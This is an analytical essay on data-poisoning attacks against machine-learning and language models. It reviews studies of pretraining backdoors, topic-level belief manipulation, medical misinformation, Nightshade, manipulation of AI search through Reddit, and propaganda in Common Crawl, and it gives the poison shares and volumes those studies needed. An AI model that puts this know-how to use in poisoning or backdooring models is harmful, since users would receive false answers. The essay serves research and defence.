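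Research on language models has tested fewer indiscriminate attacks than the attacks' names suggest. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested a "denial-of-service" attack that made models answer up to 100% of prompts containing a trigger with gibberish. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so the attack was a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publishers could put such a trigger in their own web pages to prevent language models that retrieve the pages from producing anything useful from them. These publishers would be protecting particular pages and would have no reason to ruin the model for everyone.

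So the first premise is wrong about some attackers, who say openly that they want general damage. Poison Fountain hasn't shown whether they can cause it in a large model.

### When one known input is enough

Shafahi and colleagues proposed targeted poisoning with particular attackers in mind, including a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. Another attacker might want a face-recognition system to misidentify one chosen person. A malware writer is a third case, since they have the exact file that a scanner will examine.

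These attackers differ in how much they know about their inputs in advance. The malware file can stay exactly the same. The competitor's next email may not exist yet, although it will probably resemble earlier ones. Each new photo of the chosen person will have different light and a different pose, so poison made from one photo is unlikely to work reliably on the next. Although the attacker is targeting one person, the photos of that person form a subpopulation of the model's inputs.

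The malware author knows the input best but can change the file until the scanner misses it instead of poisoning the training data. Targeted poisoning makes most sense for someone who knows an input but can't change it. For example, a seller might want a shopping site's filter to reject a photo that a rival has already published.

The other half of the premise, that one error is worth little, also depends on the case. One malicious program that gets past a scanner may be enough to break into a company. Suppose a targeted attack succeeds with probability $p$ and the error is worth $V$ to the attacker, while a subpopulation attack raises the error rate by $d$ on $n$ inputs and each error is worth $v$. The targeted attack has the higher expected value if

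$$pV > n\,d\,v$$

If a targeted attack has an 80% chance of success on its single input, and a subpopulation attack does target damage of 40 points on a group of 100, the first causes 0.8 errors on average and the second 40. An attacker gains more from the targeted attack only if its single error is worth more than 50 times as much as each error from the subpopulation attack. This is easy to imagine for the malicious program, but not for one newsletter in a junk folder.

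The line between targeted and subpopulation attacks is also less sharp in experiments than the argument suggests. Rose and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs and acknowledge that their experiments "can technically be viewed as targeted attacks against a set of points". They prefer to call them subpopulation attacks because of how they formed the groups, and because the attacks don't depend on the model getting particular members wrong.

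### Groups attackers choose and groups that are easy to harm

A malware author who releases a new variant every week illustrates the third premise. The author has last month's files but not next month's, and wants the scanner to miss all of them. A fraud ring that applies for loans under many invented identities is in the same position, because it can describe the applicants it wants approved before inventing them.

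Jagielski and colleagues point to an earlier attack of this kind by Schuster and colleagues, who poisoned word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language system. Such an attack could corrupt every translation that contains a particular word. The attacker picks the word and doesn't need to know the sentences.

However, the premise is easier to satisfy than it looks. Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of points that are close under some distance function. They allow a distance of 0 within a group and 1 between groups, so any set of inputs can be a subpopulation. Almost every aim that covers more than a few inputs but not all of them then counts as a subpopulation goal. A more informative question is whether a model can get the attacker's chosen group wrong without making many errors elsewhere.

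ClusterMatch did the most damage in the 2021 experiments, but the clusters that are easiest to harm may not be groups that any attacker cares about. FeatureMatch starts from a description of a group chosen in advance, as a real attacker with a particular aim would, though it did less damage.

An attacker who doesn't need to hit a particular group can settle for a vulnerable cluster, but the malware author can't, because the files may fall in a resistant cluster or be spread over several. The argument from attackers' motives therefore supports FeatureMatch best, although the strongest evidence of damage comes from ClusterMatch.

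### Topics as subpopulations

In language models, an obvious group for attackers to target is every question about a topic. For example, a filter function can return 1 for prompts asking whether Boeing or Airbus makes better planes and 0 for all others. These models don't choose from a fixed list of labels, so researchers have to replace the error rate with another measure, such as how often the model gives the false answer or favours the attacker's brand.

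Not everyone would call this a subpopulation attack. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) allows a trigger to be a concept in the input as well as a string of characters, so a topic could count as one. The practical difference is whether somebody has to alter the prompt, and here nobody does because customers ask about Boeing for their own reasons.

Besides their three backdoors, Zhang and colleagues tested an attack without a trigger, which they call belief manipulation. They chose 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts, such as whether Texas or California is larger. For each comparison, they wrote 50 questions, used 40 to make poisoned conversations, and kept ten for testing. The poisoned conversations always favoured one product or gave the wrong fact. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, models with 600 million to 7 billion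 parameters were biased towards the attacker's answer on the test questions, even after fine-tuning on clean data had turned them into chatbots. The largest model produced the false claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

This change fits the definition of a subpopulation attack well, because it affects only questions about the chosen comparisons and the test used questions that weren't in the poison. Zhang and colleagues call it global because it affects every user.

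Graf and colleagues tested the same idea with three pairs of companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they built the poison from 40 short texts that praised one company over the other, and tested the models on 20 other texts. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows the rise after poisoning, in percentage points, for the smallest and largest models.

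| Model size | Poisoned share of training text | Rise after pretraining | Rise after clean fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, small amounts of poison affected the larger model more. After fine-tuning, it kept little of the bias at any poisoning rate, and a rise of 2 or 3 points may be noise because there were only 60 test questions. When Graf and colleagues removed the question-and-answer markers from the poison, so that it looked more like ordinary comments, no bias remained in the largest model after fine-tuning.

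This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' result. If their 100 comparisons shared the poison equally, each got about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training text. Graf and colleagues used up to 100 times that share on a single pair, so a lack of poison doesn't explain why the bias faded. The two teams fine-tuned on different data, and Zhang and colleagues used larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

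The required volume is also a problem for a real attacker. Graf and colleagues trained the largest model on about 52 billion tokens. Poisoning even 0.001% of those tokens would take about 10,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each. They estimate that a comment has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, so an attacker who left one comment per page would have to post on about 8 million pages, around 40 times as many as for a backdoor that needs 250 documents.

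*Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the training of existing language models on text that contained false facts. One model that had answered "puck" to a question began to answer "ball" when asked directly. Raising the share of false text made wrong answers more common in models of every size, but individual answers tended to flip suddenly rather than gradually. When all the added text was false, answers shifted visibly after about 100,000 tokens. After the same exposure, answers about some facts flipped more easily than others, which resembles the variation that Rose and colleagues found between groups in census data.

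A topic can also be much more dangerous than a preference between two car makers. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by planting false information about some medical concepts and leaving others as controls. A summary by NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, reports that misinformation in as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

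Patients and doctors would ask such a model ordinary questions, so this is also a subpopulation attack, and it worked through training. The effect of a share as small as 0.001% on one topic depends on how much honest text about that topic is in the training data. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common medical concepts in The Pile, while names of specific medications were among the rarest. The same amount of false text would therefore be a much larger share of the training text about an obscure drug than about strokes, which means a much higher rate $\alpha$ in the terms of Jagielski and colleagues.

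Nightshade, a tool that Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago introduced in 2023, applies the idea to image generators. It makes faint changes to pictures so that a generator trained on them learns to connect a word with the wrong thing, such as "dog" with images of cats. In this example, the subpopulation is prompts about dogs. Users write these prompts as they normally would, and the effect again comes through training. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 poisoned images could corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available generator.

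The damage also spread to related concepts. When Shan and colleagues attacked many concepts at once, the generator became worse at prompts in general. Enough subpopulation attacks can therefore add up to an indiscriminate one, which may suit artists who want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission.

### Training or live search

All these experiments changed the model's training data. Most reports of "AI poisoning" in 2026 describe false web pages changing the answers of AI search tools, which strictly speaking isn't data poisoning. An AI search tool looks up web pages and adds their text to the model's prompt, so a false page can change the answer without changing the model.

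The best-known case began on Reddit. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a group with 46,000 followers whose members post false stories for AI companies to collect. The article calls the group r/poison, but Reddit's statement in the same article gives the name as r/poisonai. One story claimed that Donald Trump died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after Vice President JD Vance infected him. For a time, the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated this as fact in its AI summaries.

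AdNews reports that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the story, which sounds like training. But the evidence points to live search:

- DuckDuckGo explains on its help pages that its Search Assist feature scans the web for relevant content and writes a short answer from what it finds.
- The false answer cited its sources. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, these were a fake news article and an unrelated report by ABC News.
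- The timing was very tight for training. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, reported the false answer on June 25, less than three weeks after the date in the story. DuckDuckGo uses models from other companies, so one of them would have had to collect the posts, train on them and release the result in that time.
- DuckDuckGo, which said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", was able to correct the result without waiting for a new model.

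The posts could still affect training later. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content is "clearly satire", so crawlers can keep collecting it. Even then, a false belief about one man's death would cover only a very narrow topic. The group's wider aim of making AI systems unreliable is closer to Poison Fountain's. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, attributes the same aim to a growing online movement.

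The same confusion appears in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, which quotes a journalist's account of a 20-minute experiment. The journalist published a made-up ranking of tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. Schneier's title attributes this to training data, but that is too fast for training, and the chatbots almost certainly found the ranking through live search.

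Moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking said that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were secretly spamming it to influence chatbots, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. This is a real attempt to control answers on a topic for profit, so it fits the third premise well. The sellers may not care whether their posts work through training or search, but search is easier. In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, the researcher Triedman says that a snippet of 11 to 15 words can be particularly effective at influencing a model if it closely resembles the user's question.

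Some of this may also not count as an attack. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the Reddit group is doing much the same thing as brands that optimise their web pages for AI systems. A company that praises its own product truthfully in many places is advertising, even if it hopes that a language model will learn from the praise.

### Propaganda in training data

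Propaganda networks are the most serious candidates for real topic-level poisoning. For *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for articles from the Pravda network. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and the Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. DFRLab thinks the network is almost certainly intended to shape the answers of language models. If so, the aim fits the subpopulation definition, since it concerns ordinary questions about subjects such as the war in Ukraine.

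In November 2024 the Common Crawl archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site. A year later it held about 40,000. Each monthly release contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if all 40,000 articles were in a single release, they would make up only 0.002% of it. Developers also filter the archive before training on it.

To find out whether a model had learned such material, DFRLab gave the opening sentence of a known article to Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, and checked whether it could continue the text. Most of the Pravda articles are newer than that model's training data, so they couldn't be tested. The other results were mixed:

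- An article from January 2023 by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model reproduced it almost word for word.
- The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model reproduced none of the articles DFRLab tried.
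- Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl doesn't run. The archive had stored empty pages, and the model showed no sign of knowing the articles. It did reproduce a press release from the same network that didn't need JavaScript.

The RT article shows that propaganda can get into a model through training. But having a model continue an article from its first sentence tests memorization. A model may be able to reproduce a false claim and still answer that it is false when a user asks, and DFRLab didn't test this. The result also doesn't show that RT wrote the article with language models in mind.

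DFRLab predicts that the Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models. It cites the finding that 250 documents can backdoor a model, but that result was only for a backdoor, and models also train on a great deal of honest text about Ukraine. DFRLab and Graf and colleagues both suggest that the risk may be greater in languages with less text to counteract the propaganda.

Earlier investigations found Pravda content in chatbots' answers, but it came through web search. DFRLab says a developer can stop this by blocking the network's domains, whereas poison in the training data requires a full retrain. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that a full retrain isn't necessary for small models, since fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the bias they had planted. An attacker who wants an effect that outlasts the web pages, or that works when the chatbot doesn't search, still has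 a reason to poison the training data.

### What is known about attacks in practice

None of these cases is a documented subpopulation attack outside research. Documenting one would require showing that an attacker put data into a training set and that this data made the trained model's answers about a group or topic worse. The peptide sellers and the Pravda network have aims that fit such an attack, but nobody has shown that they affected a trained model. The RT article affected a model's memory, but no effect on its answers is known. Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used expired domains to poison image datasets.

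The absence of known attacks on small groups is only weak evidence that they don't happen, because the damage is hard to detect, especially for outsiders. A successful indiscriminate attack would be easier to notice, so the lack of known cases is stronger evidence that none has happened.

Surveys of practitioners don't settle what attackers want either. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of how companies perceive threats to machine learning. They write in one place that companies see poisoning as the most dangerous threat and in another that it is one of the most concerning. Both descriptions are about what companies fear and treat poisoning as a single category. Testing the three premises would require asking companies which poisoning attacks they had suffered and which inputs the attackers had tried to affect.
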